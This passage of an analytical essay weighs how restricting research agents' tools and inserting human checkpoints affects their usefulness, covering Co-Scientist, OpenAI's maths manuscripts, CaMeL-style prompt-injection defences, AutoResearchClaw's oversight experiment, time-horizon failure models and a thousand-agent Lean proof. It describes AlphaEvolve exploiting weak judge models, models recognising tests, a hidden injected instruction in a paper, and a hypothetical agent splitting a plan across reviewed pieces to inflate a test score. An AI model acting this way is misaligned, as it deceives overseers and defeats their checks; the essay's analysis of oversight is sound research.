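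| Proposals tested | Outcome in the laboratory |
|---|---|
| 5 drugs that oncologists chose from 30 suggestions | 3 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| 3 compounds with no earlier evidence against this cancer | 1 inhibited leukaemia cells |
| 7 drug combinations | 5 worked better together in one type of leukaemia cell, 3 in another |
| 3 targets for treating liver fibrosis, with matching drugs | 2 reduced fibrosis in small lab-grown liver tissues |

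The three successful drugs in the first row already had some evidence supporting them, so the second row is a harder test of originality. The one success in that row, KIRA6, was 18 times more potent against one type of leukaemia cell than against non-leukaemia control cells. But it was less potent against two of the other three leukaemia types than against the control cells, so a dose high enough to treat those cancers might also harm healthy cells.

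Gottweis and colleagues stress that success in a dish does not mean a drug will help patients. The experiments also had no comparison group of drugs that oncologists picked without Co-Scientist. Experts on a disease can often name compounds that kill its cells, so it is hard to say how much Co-Scientist added.

In another test, Co-Scientist had to explain how certain pieces of DNA that carry antibiotic-resistance genes spread between species of bacteria. A research group had already found the answer but had not published it. After two days, Co-Scientist's top-ranked hypothesis matched the group's finding that these pieces of DNA use the tails of many different viruses to enter new hosts. This is good evidence that the system can produce an expert-level hypothesis, although the group's experiments were still needed to show that the hypothesis was true.

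Leaving the experiments to people keeps them in physical control of the laboratory but limits the time saved. If finding a hypothesis takes one month of a two-year project, a system that does it instantly shortens the project by only about 4%. The gain can be much larger if better hypotheses prevent several failed experiments. Gottweis and colleagues did not measure either effect.

### Mathematics with almost no freedom to act

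Some research requires no experiments and few actions. In October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that they form 372 groups of related results and came from an evaluation on roughly 4,000 problems. Most followed one fixed procedure and took about three hours of computing on average in ChatGPT's Pro mode. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* (2026), the model usually received a single prompt.

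Press accounts do not say whether the model could search the web or run code while it worked. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* adds that OpenAI did not publish the prompts. The release therefore shows that a model can do a lot of mathematics without human help along the way, but not that it can do so without tools. Clearer evidence that a model can work without tools comes from an easier task. In 2025, an experimental OpenAI model solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad with no internet, tools or code, as The Decoder's *OpenAI’s math gold* reported.

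Mathematics suits a restricted system because a problem usually fits in a prompt and its solution is text, so the model does not have to collect data or operate equipment. A failed attempt wastes computing time but damages nothing. OpenAI could pose 4,000 problems and keep only the results worth publishing, which a laboratory could hardly do with 4,000 experiments.

A reader can also check a proof without trusting its author or knowing how the author found it. If the proof is written in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics, a program can verify every step. OpenAI released Lean versions of many but not all of the proofs, so people still have to check the rest. Retraction Watch reported that the company withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error.

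Restricting tools therefore hinders agents less in mathematics than in most research, but it can still hinder them. Miao and colleagues' agent, for example, completed more proofs when it had live web access, although it may have found some of them online. Very long computer-checked proofs have also needed teams of agents that can run the checker and repair mistakes.

### What fixed tool use costs

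Most research needs more than a prompt, so a designer has to decide how far to restrict an agent's tools. CaMeL, introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025), lets an agent keep ordinary tools such as email but fixes in advance how it will use them. One model reads only the user's request and writes a short program that calls the tools. A second model, which has no tools, reads untrusted material such as web pages and extracts the information the program needs. CaMeL also tracks where each piece of information came from and checks it against security rules before passing it to a tool.

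Suppose a researcher asks such an agent to summarise a paper and email the summary to a colleague. The paper contains a hidden instruction to send the researcher's unpublished results to a stranger. The agent fixed its sequence of steps before reading the paper, so the instruction cannot add another email, though it could still make the summary wrong.

Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a test of office work such as email, banking and travel booking. An unrestricted agent completed 84%. CaMeL therefore completed about 92% as many tasks as the unrestricted agent, but with a security guarantee that does not depend on the model detecting an attack.

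A later test found a much larger loss of task success. *AgentSys* (2026), which presents a competing defence, reports that CaMeL completed only 30% of AgentDojo tasks when nobody was attacking the agent, though no attacks succeeded against it. In the same comparison, an agent with a light defence that only marks untrusted text completed 60%. If that agent performs about as well as an unrestricted one, CaMeL cuts task success by about half. Differences in model and setup probably explain much of the gap between the two tests, and the developers of a competing system have little reason to tune CaMeL carefully.

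Newer systems try to avoid this loss by checking each tool call as it happens, so the agent can change its plan. *SecureGARD* (2026) translates different tools' calls into a common set of actions and applies fixed rules to them, taking into account what has already happened in the task. No attack succeeded against it on three sets of tests, including AgentDojo, and it completed more tasks under attack than the other defences compared. *ClawGuard* (2026) tested an agent on web, operating-system and software tasks while refusing every action that would have needed approval, and found the overall loss in task success was limited.

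The drawbacks of tool restrictions have therefore probably shrunk since CaMeL, but the guarantee is also weaker. *SecureGARD* had no failures on the attacks in its tests, whereas CaMeL's design rules out certain attacks whatever their wording. *SecureGARD* also leaves long tasks, which matter most for research, largely unexplored.

CaMeL's approach would probably be more limiting in research than in office work. An agent can plan an email before reading the attachment, but a researcher usually decides on the next experiment after seeing the last result. A program written in advance could include some choices, such as repeating a run if the score is low, but it could not easily include a response to an unexpected result.

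### Could narrow services replace general agents?

Years before AlphaEvolve, the engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that society could get the benefits of very advanced AI from a collection of narrow systems, which he calls services. The Alignment Forum's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service as a system that delivers bounded results for a task, using bounded resources in bounded time. A translation program, for example, might become far better than any human translator without acquiring goals beyond translating the text it is given.

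Drexler observes that AI research itself consists of tasks that AI can automate. If AI services can carry out those tasks, they can help build new services, including ones for jobs that nobody had previously automated. Together, the services could eventually do anything a general agent can do, with people monitoring the results and deciding which services to build. At EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, Drexler described agents as useful products but not central to this picture. He concludes that a single general agent would add no compelling value.

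AlphaEvolve supports part of this argument. It sped up the training of Gemini models, which power AlphaEvolve, so a narrow system has already helped improve its own successors. It did so without choosing its own goals or having general access to Google's computers.

The argument is weaker when nobody can write an evaluator. Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve works best when small improvements in a candidate produce small improvements in its score, and they doubt it is the right tool for problems that need deep new insights. Much scientific work consists of tasks that no formula can reliably score, such as finding a good question, noticing that an experiment measured the wrong thing, or explaining a surprising result.

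Alignment research has the same difficulty. Chen and colleagues could automate work on sycophancy because they had a test for it. Google DeepMind also lists safety measures for its most advanced models among AlphaEvolve's applications. But researchers have no agreed score for whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals, or whether an explanation of its internal workings is correct. A low rate of bad behaviour in tests could mean that the model is safe or that it recognises when it is being tested. A system that tries thousands of changes to improve the score might find a change that only makes the model better at recognising tests.

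A language model could judge results when no formula can score them. AlphaEvolve can already use one to assess qualities such as a program's simplicity. But in experiments by Georgiev and colleagues, cheap language models did some of the scoring, and AlphaEvolve exploited their mistakes. A stronger judge would presumably be harder to fool, but the system searching for its weaknesses would also be stronger.

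Narrow systems may therefore provide most of a full agent's benefit on problems whose solutions can be scored reliably, and little of it elsewhere. If such problems account for a quarter of the gain a full agent would bring to a laboratory, a narrow system that delivers all of that quarter and nothing more has an R of 0.25.

### Dangers that return when the tools are joined

A narrow tool set removes most of an agent's direct dangers. AlphaEvolve's model cannot email anybody, browse to a malicious page or delete a user's files, as long as a sandbox confines the programs it writes. It sees mainly the user's instructions, earlier programs and their scores, so a stranger has few places to hide an instruction. Co-Scientist reads web pages, and a malicious page could distort its hypotheses, but the system cannot order chemicals or start an experiment.

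Withholding dangerous knowledge is as hard with Co-Scientist as with a chat assistant, because a user with a laboratory could carry out a harmful experiment it suggested. Co-Scientist is supposed to reject unsafe research goals and hypotheses, but this protection depends on the system's judgment.

AlphaEvolve's fixed evaluator offers unusually good control over the danger of faster capabilities research. The system works only on problems for which somebody has supplied a way to score solutions, so a company could let it improve safety tests but not model training. Its owner, Google, has a commercial reason to allow model training too, and chose to use it for both. According to Google DeepMind, the payments company Klarna used AlphaEvolve to double the training speed of one of its largest language-type models.

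Combining several narrow systems can make up for much of what each one lacks. Georgiev and colleagues combined three of them on a problem about sets that contain a line in every direction. AlphaEvolve found a general construction, the reasoning system Deep Think proved that it worked, and AlphaProof translated the proof into Lean. In four dimensions, the proof was too difficult for AlphaProof, so the mathematicians had to check it themselves.

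That combination was harmless because it produced only mathematics. The same approach is riskier when one of the tools reads private files and another sends messages. The sycophancy researcher's three operations would also restrict the agent much less if she added one for writing new tests, because the agent could then choose its own goals.

The person who carries results from one tool to the next acts as a check but also slows the work down, so there will be pressure to automate that step. Gottweis and colleagues expect that Co-Scientist could eventually connect to automated laboratories and run a closed loop of hypotheses and experiments. Drexler also warns that services could help people build dangerous general agents, and says that more study is needed on how to keep combinations of services from behaving like agents. A collection of narrow tools becomes an agent once a program decides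 which tool to call next and what to do with the result.

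## Work handed over in short pieces: an experiment with seven levels of oversight

The program AutoResearchClaw makes such decisions. Its agents can work through 23 stages, from defining the topic to checking the finished paper's citations, without any human decisions. Liu and colleagues also built it so that a person can step in after any stage, which means it can also work by short-horizon delegation.

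### Ten topics under seven regimes

Liu and colleagues had an AI system take ten small machine-learning topics from idea to paper under seven regimes, which differed only in where humans guided the system. A run counted as valid if it produced a paper, and a paper counted as accepted if it scored at least 5 out of 10.

| Regime | Stages with guidance | Valid papers | Mean quality of valid papers | Share of valid papers accepted | Accepted per ten topics attempted | Interventions |
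|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | None | 8 | 4.03 | 25% | 2 | 0 |
| Three gates | Literature screening, experiment design, final quality review | 10 | 5.03 | 50% | 5 | 3 |
| Early checks only | Literature screening, hypotheses, experiment design | 8 | 4.28 | 37.5% | 3 | 3 |
| Late checks only | Analysis of results, paper draft, final quality review | 6 | 5.08 | 50% | 3 | 3 |
| Six targeted checks | All the early and late checks | 8 | 7.27 | 87.5% | 7 | 6 |
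| Phase boundaries | Eight stages | 7 | 4.86 | 42.9% | 3 | 8 |
| Every stage | All 23 | 10 | 5.19 | 50% | 5 | 23 |

The published acceptance rates leave out runs that never produced a paper, which overstates the success of regimes that often fail. For example, late checks and three gates both have a rate of 50%, but late checks led to three accepted papers and three gates led to five. Six targeted checks still did best when counted per ten topics, with seven accepted papers compared with two for full autonomy.

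More oversight did not reliably help. Guidance at eight phase boundaries produced fewer accepted papers than guidance at three gates. Across the ten topics, guidance at three gates took 30 interventions and produced three more accepted papers than full autonomy, or ten interventions per extra paper. The six targeted checks took 12 interventions per extra paper, and approval at every stage took 77.

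### The experiment that measured nothing

Early and late checks fix different problems. Early guidance can stop the agents from planning a study they cannot finish. On one topic, it cut a design from 240 combinations of settings to a feasible 60. Late guidance keeps a paper's conclusions in line with its measurements, but it cannot supply missing measurements. Of the 13 runs that failed across all seven regimes, 11 stopped at the drafting stage, where the system does not write a paper unless it has usable results.

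One topic shows why a finished paper is not enough. The agents had to find out which way of splitting the data in cross-validation works best for choosing a model when data are scarce. Cross-validation estimates how well a model will predict new data by repeatedly training it on part of a dataset and testing it on the rest.

Under full autonomy, the agents compared eight strategies and measured exactly zero bias and zero variance for each. The experiment therefore could not distinguish between the strategies, but the system still wrote a complete paper. Its safeguard against invented numbers did not block the paper because the zeros were real measurements.

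With six targeted checks, the agents had instructions to confirm that the strategies gave different results, make sure the slowest strategy fitted the time limit, and claim only what the logs supported. The resulting paper compared nine procedures, found differences between them and stated its limitations. It scored 8.0, while the paper produced autonomously scored 4.0.

This is a good argument for checking an experiment before anyone writes it up, but the check may not need a person. During the autonomous run, an automatic test warned that the conditions were identical, but the run continued. A rule that stopped the run at that warning would have caught the same fault. In the guided run, one of the system's AI critics questioned whether the design could detect any differences, so part of the difference between the two runs may be luck.

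### How far to trust the ranking

With only ten topics, chance alone would produce a gap as large as seven against two about 7% of the time if full autonomy and the six targeted checks were equally good. It would produce a gap as large as seven against five about two-thirds of the time. The average quality of the papers also leaves out failed runs. If each failed run counts as zero, six targeted checks average 5.8 and approval at every stage averages 5.2.

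The human guidance was also scripted, so the experiment measures how much good advice helps at a given stage, not whether a busy researcher would give it. The advice on cross-validation named the exact fault in the autonomous run. If its writer already knew about that fault, the comparison overstates what a researcher would catch in advance.

Scripting also makes the result for approval at every stage hard to explain. Liu and colleagues think that approvals at unimportant stages added noise. But each regime was supposed to receive the same guidance at the stages it covered, so runs with approval at every stage should have had all the advice given at the six targeted checks. Because the guidance was scripted, nobody could have become tired or careless. The six-check regime had extra pauses when the system was uncertain, which may have helped, but chance is at least as plausible an explanation.

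The number of interventions is uncertain too. The table lists 6 for the targeted checks and 23 for approval at every stage, while the text gives 19 and 29. The extra pauses could account for the 19, and stages repeated after a change of plan could account for the 29, though Liu and colleagues do not explain the difference. If the higher figures are also per run, each extra accepted paper took 38 interventions with targeted checks and 97 with approval at every stage. Targeted checks would still require far fewer interventions per extra accepted paper, but would lose most of their relative advantage.

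A language model judged the papers, and a separate test gives reason to doubt its reliability. When Liu and colleagues turned off the safeguard against invented numbers, the number of accepted papers rose from three out of ten to five out of ten, but three of those five contained values that no experiment had produced.

Guidance also made much less difference on a broader test of 25 topics, which graded only the experiments and their analysis against a detailed rubric. The six-check regime scored 0.648 out of 1, and full autonomy scored 0.596. Most of the improvement came from better analysis of the results, while the experiments ran only slightly more successfully.

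A laboratory short of human time could instead run the autonomous system several times and keep the best paper. Each run costs about $3 to $15 in model usage. Liu and colleagues tried three runs per topic, and the best paper was accepted on three of ten topics, compared with two of ten for single runs. If every attempt had an independent 20% chance of acceptance, three attempts would succeed on about half the topics. The shortfall suggests that the agents tend to fail on the same topics, although ten topics are too few to be sure. Repetition also raised the average quality to 5.62, higher than any single-run regime except the one with six targeted checks, so the cut-off at 5 may understate the benefit.

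### An earlier comparison with real researchers

Unlike this experiment, the earlier *Agent Laboratory* (Schmidgall, Su and colleagues, 2025) had live participants. It compared two ways of running a group of machine-learning research agents. In autonomous mode, a person supplied only the research idea. In co-pilot mode, the system stopped after each subtask, such as the literature review or the experiments, and a researcher either let it continue or sent the work back with notes.

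Outside reviewers gave the autonomous papers an average of 3.8 out of 10 and the co-pilot papers 4.38. Papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, average about 5.85. Human involvement made the papers sounder and clearer but hardly changed their contribution to the field.

The researchers who steered the system were less impressed. They rated the quality of their experiments at 2.38 out of 5, whereas reviewers had given 3.2 to autonomous papers from the same model. A researcher with a particular study in mind is probably harder to satisfy than a reviewer. The researchers also said they had difficulty getting the agents to do exactly what they wanted.

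Real people therefore added about 0.6 points, while the scripted guidance in AutoResearchClaw added more than three. Newer models may follow advice better, and the two scales differ. The choice of judge could also matter a great deal. When Schmidgall and colleagues had language models review the autonomous papers too, the models scored them 6.1 and people scored them 3.8, a gap about four times the improvement from human involvement.

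### An eight-hour task, whole or in pieces

Neither experiment shows how the value of checking changes as AI models improve, but a simple model of failure based on METR's time horizon measure can show this. An agent's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled human needs for tasks that the agent has a 50% chance of completing.

In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, showed that a constant failure rate fitted METR's data well. METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. If an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute's worth of work, its chance of completing a task of length t is

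S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

where h is the 50% time horizon. An agent with a four-hour horizon completes a four-hour task half the time and an eight-hour task a quarter of the time. Doubling the length squares the chance of success, because the agent has to get through both halves. Ord suggests that long tasks consist of many steps, any of which can ruin the whole, and that agents are poor at recovering from earlier mistakes.

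Suppose a person gives an agent an eight-hour task and checks it only at the end. An agent with a four-hour horizon succeeds 25% of the time. If it starts again after each failure, it needs four attempts on average, or 32 hours of work.

Now suppose that the person divides the task into eight one-hour pieces and checks each one perfectly. The agent completes a piece with probability 2^(−1/4), or 84%, and repeats only the pieces that fail. Each piece takes 1.19 attempts on average, so the whole task takes about 9.5 hours and 9.5 reviews. In general, pieces of length L require

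agent-hours = t × 2^(L/h)

reviews = (t/L) × 2^(L/h)

An agent-hour here means work that would take a skilled person an hour. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so an agent may finish a one-hour piece in minutes.

| Length of each piece | Agent-hours, h = 4 | Reviews, h = 4 | Agent-hours, h = 40 | Reviews, h = 40 |
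|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 hours (unbroken) | 32 | 4 | 9.2 | 1.1 |
| 4 hours | 16 | 4 | 8.6 | 2.1 |
| 2 hours | 11.3 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 4.1 |
| 1 hour | 9.5 | 9.5 | 8.1 | 8.1 |
| 30 minutes | 8.7 | 17.4 | 8.1 | 16.1 |

For the weaker agent, hourly checks cut the work by 70%. A single check at the midpoint halves it without adding any reviews, because a mistake in one four-hour half no longer makes the agent redo good work in the other. For the stronger agent, hourly checks save about one hour of machine work but require seven more reviews, which probably take the person more time than the agent saves.

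### Counting the reviewer's time

Short pieces save human time only if reviews are quick, because each piece adds the fixed review time in Yang and Ma's model. In an invented example, each review takes five minutes, plus another five for every hour of work it covers.

With a four-hour horizon, reviewing unbroken runs takes three hours of human time per finished task, because the person has to read four full attempts and reject three, while reviewing hourly pieces takes 95 minutes. With a 40-hour horizon, reviewing unbroken runs is faster, taking 52 minutes compared with 81 for hourly pieces. The two approaches take the same amount of human time at a horizon of about 8.4 hours, slightly longer than the task.

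If a person would need six hours to do the same task with a chat assistant, the retained benefit of hourly pieces is 2.8 for the weaker agent and 0.57 for the stronger one. The same restriction that nearly triples the gain from one model could therefore reduce the gain from its successor by about two fifths.

### Does the failure rate stay constant?

Ord no longer thinks so. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, published in February 2026, he accepted an analysis by Gus Hamilton that adds a second number, k, to the formula:

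S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

The failure rate is constant if k is 1, falls during a task if k is less than 1 and rises if k is greater than 1. Hamilton found values around 0.6 for AI agents. Such an agent does worse on short tasks, and better on very long ones, than the constant-rate model predicts for the same horizon. METR's figures fit this pattern for short tasks. The constant-rate model implies that the horizon for 80% success should be about a third of the 50% horizon. The original METR paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that it was only a quarter to a sixth as long.

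The curve could also fall because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, even if agents do not become more reliable as they work. For example, an agent might have a one-hour horizon on half of all tasks and a 16-hour horizon on the other half, with a constant failure rate within each task. It would complete 73% of one-hour tasks. A constant-rate model based on that figure alone would predict success on 8% of eight-hour tasks, but the agent would complete 36%, nearly all of them from the easier half. Its failure rate would appear to fall although it never changed within any task.

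Zhao (2026) proved in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that curves like METR's cannot distinguish between these explanations. Repeated runs can help, because if an agent tends to succeed every time on some tasks and fail every time on others of the same length, differences between tasks explain much of the curve. Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no evidence of a falling failure rate within tasks for any model. For five leading models in the older of two datasets, the results pointed to a rising rate.

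That conclusion depends on assumptions the data cannot confirm, such as that separate batches of runs are independent. In the newer dataset, the evidence for a rising rate disappeared when Zhao used only tasks for which METR had timed people. The rising rate may also just reflect that a task's difficulty for an agent grows faster than the time a person needs for it.

The eight-hour example comes out differently under each possibility. A k of 2 is roughly what Zhao's estimates for leading models imply.

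| Failure rate during a task | h = 4, unbroken | h = 4, hourly pieces | h = 40, unbroken | h = 40, hourly pieces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falls (k = 0.6) | 22.9 agent-hours | 10.8 | 10.4 | 8.6 |
| Constant (k = 1) | 32 | 9.5 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
| Rises (k = 2) | 128 | 8.4 | 8.2 | 8.0 |

In every row, short pieces save the weaker agent at least half of its work and the stronger agent at most about a sixth. The main conclusion therefore holds even if the constant-rate model is wrong. The first row assumes that each piece restarts at the high initial failure rate. If agents become more reliable as they get to know a project, it would be better to check their work without starting a new session.

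### Imperfect reviews and work that does not divide

The assumption of perfect checks matters more. In the experiment with programmers by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants fixed 39% of the hidden defects in an agent's code. Suppose that a reviewer catches the same share of failed one-hour pieces from the agent with a four-hour horizon. The chance that all eight approved pieces are sound is then 42%. With a reviewer who catches 90%, it is 86%. If the agent instead worked for eight hours and was checked once at the end, an approved run would be sound 35% of the time with the weaker reviewer and 77% with the better one. Hourly checks help with either reviewer, but one check at the end by the better reviewer can do more good than hourly checks by the weaker one.

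The example also assumes that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. On tasks that would take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying a task that the agent always fails wastes time however the work is divided. With short pieces, though, the person learns sooner, after an hour or two, that one piece is beyond the agent and can do it by hand.

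Some work cannot be divided into self-contained hour-long pieces. METR tries to choose tasks that do not split into independent parts, and gives the example of debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem. Research is often similar, so a person who stops the agent every hour may not be able to tell whether the work so far is correct. In the cross-validation study, the first results provided a natural checkpoint. Before then, a reviewer could have judged only the plan and the code.

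### Which horizon applies

The best length for a piece depends on the agent's time horizon, and METR's estimates for recent models are imprecise. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours (Lee, 2026, *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, at roughly 16 hours according to *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

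METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. When it introduced those tasks in January, METR (2026) already acknowledged that the latest models failed relatively few of them. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities most relevant to AI research were also becoming harder to measure.

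Horizons seem to be much shorter on everyday work inside AI companies than on METR's tasks. Using data that OpenAI and Google released about their own use of AI, the November 2026 commentary *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* finds that models reached 80% success on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools, and nine minutes at Google. Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours on METR's tasks. The commentary also cites an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that puts the strongest available models at 30 to 40 hours.

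Part of the difference comes from whose work is timed. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and a specialist who knows it well might be up to ten times faster. METR's tasks also have clear instructions and automatic scoring, which real work often lacks. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

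The advice depends heavily on which figure is used. Under the constant-rate model, 80% success at 16 minutes implies a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes. An agent with that horizon would complete an unbroken eight-hour task about once in 800 attempts. With perfect hourly checks, it would need 18.5 agent-hours, and with checks every 15 minutes, just under ten. An agent with a 40-hour horizon would usually finish the same task without checks. A laboratory can avoid much of this uncertainty by recording how often agents fail on its own projects. It can then lengthen the pieces only for the kinds of work where failures are rare.

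### What short pieces withhold

Frequent checks make it harder for an agent to carry out a long plan unobserved. If a person checked every hour, an agent with a harmful plan that took eight hours would face eight reviews. If each review had an independent one-in-five chance of exposing the plan, the agent would have only a 17% chance of getting past all eight.

But the reviews may not be independent, since the same person could overlook the same kind of clue each time. The plan may also be invisible in any single piece. Suppose the sycophancy researcher's agent is trying to make a retrained model look better than it is. In one piece, it collects training examples, a few of which resemble the test. In the next, it writes a filter that keeps those examples. Later, it accurately reports that the test score improved. Each piece could pass a reasonable review, and the researcher would find the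 problem only by comparing the final training data with the test.

Code, comments and saved notes also remain after the agent is stopped, and they can carry a plan into the next session even if the model has no memory of the last one. AutoResearchClaw deliberately saves lessons after each run about what went wrong and how to avoid it, including feedback from human reviewers, and adds the relevant ones to the instructions for later runs. A lesson's weight halves every 30 days, which Liu and colleagues found was long enough for it to influence the next three to five runs.

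Text from these notes, the stored lessons, leaked into nine of 20 audited papers, though nothing in the study suggests that the agents used the notes to hide a plan. A designer could clear the notes between runs, which may make results only slightly worse. With three attempts per topic, the system without stored lessons completed nine papers instead of ten, and two were accepted instead of three. A less drastic option is to have the reviewer read the notes along with the work.

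AutoResearchClaw can also reduce its own oversight. An optional feature pauses a run when the system is uncertain, and adjusts the threshold for pausing based on people's past responses. Stages that people nearly always approve eventually proceed without a pause. This saves time if approvals reflect careful review, but Claude Code users approved 97% of permission prompts, many of them probably without much thought. An agent that behaved well for long enough, or whose reviewers approved its work without reading it, would work unsupervised for longer stretches.

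Handing over work in short pieces does little to prevent harm that takes only seconds. A typical turn in Claude Code lasts under a minute, but that is long enough for an agent to delete a folder or upload a file, so this design still needs a sandbox or an automatic reviewer for individual actions.

If six well-placed checks really can raise the share of acceptable machine-learning papers from two in ten to seven in ten, checkpoints speed up capabilities research rather than slow it down.

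## Teams of agents and the limits of human attention

Checkpoints depend on one person being able to follow one project. In November 2026, Anthropic described a mathematical project on which 1,000 agents worked at once, too many for anyone to follow step by step. Such teams show what a laboratory gives up when it requires human approval. The best evidence comes from mathematics, where a computer can check the result, and there is less from machine-learning research and software.

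### Fermat's Last Theorem, twice

Fermat's Last Theorem states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles published the first correct proof, which was 129 pages long, in 1995. Two months after mathematicians began checking an earlier version, one of them asked a question that exposed a serious gap, and Wiles spent another year repairing it. Writing a proof in Lean reduces the risk of such a gap, but somebody first has to spell out all the steps that human readers skip.

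Dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean in 11 days in August 2026, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*. They followed a simplified version of Wiles's argument, so the mathematics was already known. One researcher, Tianyi Peng, occasionally told them what to prioritise, with remarks such as "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority". Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* adds that people wrote no mathematics, and no Lean beyond the one-line statement of the theorem. The agents usually checked that a statement was true before trying to prove it, which caught several false ones early.

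Human judgment still mattered when the project got stuck. In the first attempts, the agents lost track of each other's work and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic switched to Prove2Me, a platform from Peng's research group that keeps a map of which statements depend on which others, so agents can see what to prove next.

*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) then repeated the project without Prove2Me or a researcher's guidance. One agent led the other 999, which acted as its helpers.

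| | August run | Thousand-agent run |
|---|---|---|
| Agents | Dozens | 1,000 |
| Time | 11 days | 28.7 hours |
| Text written by the model | About 6 billion tokens | About 2 billion tokens |
| Length of the proof | 13 million lines | Just under 2 million lines |
| Coordination | Prove2Me | A database and a shared code repository |
| Human guidance during the run | Occasional priorities | None |

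A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. The text from the thousand-agent run would cost about $80,000 at $40 per million output tokens, the price given in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That excludes the cost of the text the agents read.

The Russian technology site ixbt.com reports in *Anthropic заставила 1000 ИИ-агентов самостоятельно восстановить доказательство теоремы Ферма за 28,7 часа* (2026) that the lead gave each of the 60 statements to a group of 16 or 17 helpers to prove. After about 27 minutes, the team had proved three. The helpers considered 47 of the others too hard for the time available, so the lead postponed those and moved nearly everyone to the remaining ten, which took about 70 minutes. Later, the helpers increasingly created their own subtasks and started on them without waiting for instructions.

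The hardest statement was the Langlands–Tunnell theorem, on which Wiles's proof depends. One agent had put the chance of finishing it below 1%. The lead eventually assigned about 750 helpers to it, and they divided it into 2,418 subtasks, nested up to ten levels deep. They finished after 28.4 hours, and Lean confirmed the whole proof 18 minutes later.

The thousand agents were about nine times as fast as the August team, but they had a head start and a newer model. Martin and colleagues gave them the 59 intermediate results to aim for, the necessary definitions, a one-sentence sketch of the route, and 47 lemmas (smaller results) that the August agents had already proved. The run is good evidence that a large team can organise itself with ordinary tools once it has a list of goals, but weaker evidence on whether the team could have drawn up that list.

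### What the thousand agents were allowed to do

Nobody approved individual actions in the thousand-agent run, but other restrictions applied. Each agent worked in its own sandbox, which had a command line, a file editor, Lean and Lean's mathematical library, but no internet access. The sandbox's only outside connection was to a gateway, which passed requests to the model, the database and the code repository.

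An automatic reviewer checked every shell command and file edit before it took effect, and a separate monitor examined all the team's actions without delaying the work. Agents could edit their own copies of the project freely, but a grading program checked the proofs they submitted to the shared version.

People chose the theorem, the 60 statements, the starting material and the division into a lead and helpers. A program reminded the lead 19 times how much time was left and encouraged it to keep going. No person had to make a decision during the run, which puts it at or very near the top of the scale by Feng and colleagues.

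The closed environment probably hindered the team little, because everything it needed was already inside. Requiring human approval would have held it back far more. But although the sandbox cut the agents off from the internet, they still exchanged notes and assignments through the database, so a mistaken or harmful idea could have spread through the team without leaving the closed environment.

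### Teams on other kinds of work

Other agent teams have worked at a similar scale. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that in September 2026, 10,000 OpenAI agents worked together to solve a famous mathematical problem in a few days. Business Today's *Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* reports that more than 1,000 agents built a prototype operating system in eight days, with drivers, windows and an installer.

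Smaller teams can also do a lot without help. In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes having 16 agents write a compiler, which turns source code into a program a computer can run. The project cost about $20,000, and the compiler could compile the Linux kernel. A web browser built by Cursor's agents was less successful. In *Agent swarms and the new model economics*, Lin calls it a proof of concept that fell far short of polished software. Part of the reason may be that agents can test a compiler by checking whether it builds Linux, but they have no simple test for whether a browser is pleasant to use.

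Adding agents also helps with some problems more than others. Naam argues in *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?* that larger teams solve many problems faster but gain much less ability to solve harder ones. Anthropic's Frontier Red Team found that coordination is much harder when agents depend on one another's work, as they do in large software projects. The Langlands–Tunnell result is a partial counterexample, since 750 agents finished something that one agent had considered almost hopeless. But Lean checked each piece separately, so a faulty piece could not undermine the others unnoticed.

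In alignment research, the closest 2026 example is the sycophancy experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which people made decisions only before and after the run. The agents' 221 half-hour training runs took roughly 110 hours of processor time. A researcher starting each run herself, one after another, would have had to be at her desk for about 14 eight-hour days. The experiment worked without supervision because a separate program scored every attempt, much as in the Fermat project, though the score was easier to exploit than Lean.

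### How much AI has sped up research at Anthropic

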